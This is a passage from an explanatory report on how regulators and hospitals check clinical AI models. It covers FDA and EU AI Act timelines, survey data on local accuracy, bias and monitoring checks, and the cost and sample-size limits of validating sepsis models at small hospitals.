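US rules are still developing. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Congress has also told the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment. In August 2026, the agency released a discussion paper on generative AI, which imposes no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*. The FDA is considering silent trials as one test for these products.

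The EU's AI Act classes many medical systems as high-risk. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. A buyer should confirm in the official text which date applies to its product. EU medical device law applies in the meantime.

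*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification will require a new conformity assessment, unless the provider defined and documented the change in the original assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that description has to be.

Neither system guarantees that a model will work at a particular hospital, that its default threshold will suit the staff, or that anyone there will notice when it deteriorates. An authorised update can meet its targets on the manufacturer's test patients and still do worse at Westfen.

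### How often hospitals make these checks

The best evidence comes from the 2024 answers to a national survey of US hospitals, which Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analysed in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. The table covers hospitals that used predictive models.

| Check on the hospital's own data, for most or all predictive models | Share of hospitals |
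|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.6% |
| Bias | 52.9% |
| Monitoring after launch | 53.3% |
| All three | 46.7% |
| None of the three | 32.6% |

MedTech Dive reports that the figure for accuracy checks was 61% in 2023, based on a separate study. The two studies may have counted partial checking differently, so the small rise is weak evidence of progress.

Actual practice could well be worse than the table suggests. About half of the hospitals that received the survey replied, and one person answered for each. The questions covered the share of models each hospital had evaluated, not how well, so a hospital that looked at 50 patients could give the same answer as one that ran a six-month silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

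Hospitals are also adopting tools that are harder to test. Of the hospitals that did none of the three checks for most of their predictive models, 28% were already using generative AI in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that the share of all hospitals using generative AI built into the health record rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Including other generative AI tools, which the 2024 survey did not count, the 2025 share was 77%.

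### Repeated local validation and small hospitals

In 2023, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that recurring local validation should replace external validation. Much of the evidence supports them, since good performance at one hospital is weak evidence of good performance at the next and may not last. At Westfen, the supplier's five-hospital study did not predict the model's sensitivity, its positive predictive value or the problems on the surgical wards.

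The main objection to validating tools every year is the cost. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using AI used it for an average of about nine of the survey's 16 purposes. Validating one tool for each purpose every year would mean starting a new study roughly every six weeks. Someone also has to establish what each patient had, which for many conditions means paying clinicians to read records.

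Small hospitals may have too few cases a year to test a model promptly, even if they can afford the work. At Westfen's rate of sepsis, a hospital with 500 ward stays a year would have 20 cases a year and need five years to reach the usual minimum of 100. Even large institutions run short of patients when they divide them into groups. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes a Stanford audit of a model that identifies patients who may need to discuss their wishes for future care. The team had 409 labels from clinicians that fitted the audit's design, but only 225 remained after it linked them to predictions and demographic data. Results for many subgroups were inconclusive because they were based on fewer than ten patients.

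Twenty cases are still enough to reveal a severe failure. If a model's true sensitivity is 60%, it has about a 0.2% chance of finding five or fewer of 20 cases, so a result that bad would justify stopping at once. A sample of this size would probably reveal a failure like the one in the kidney trial, but not a drop in sensitivity from 60% to 50%.

Replacing external validation with local testing alone would leave small hospitals worse off, because results from other hospitals are the only precise ones they have. External validation also lets any hospital reject a poor product before spending money on a local test. A large hospital should use both external validation and a local test, and repeat the local test after any major change in its patients, equipment or software. A small hospital can reasonably rely on external results from several hospitals like itself, then check locally that the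 inputs arrive correctly, count the alarms for a few weeks and review every missed case it learns of.

Small hospitals can also pool their cases. Ten hospitals with 20 sepsis cases a year each would have 200, enough for a useful estimate of average sensitivity. Each hospital should still check its own alarm counts and missing inputs, since a broken laboratory feed at one hospital would barely change the average.
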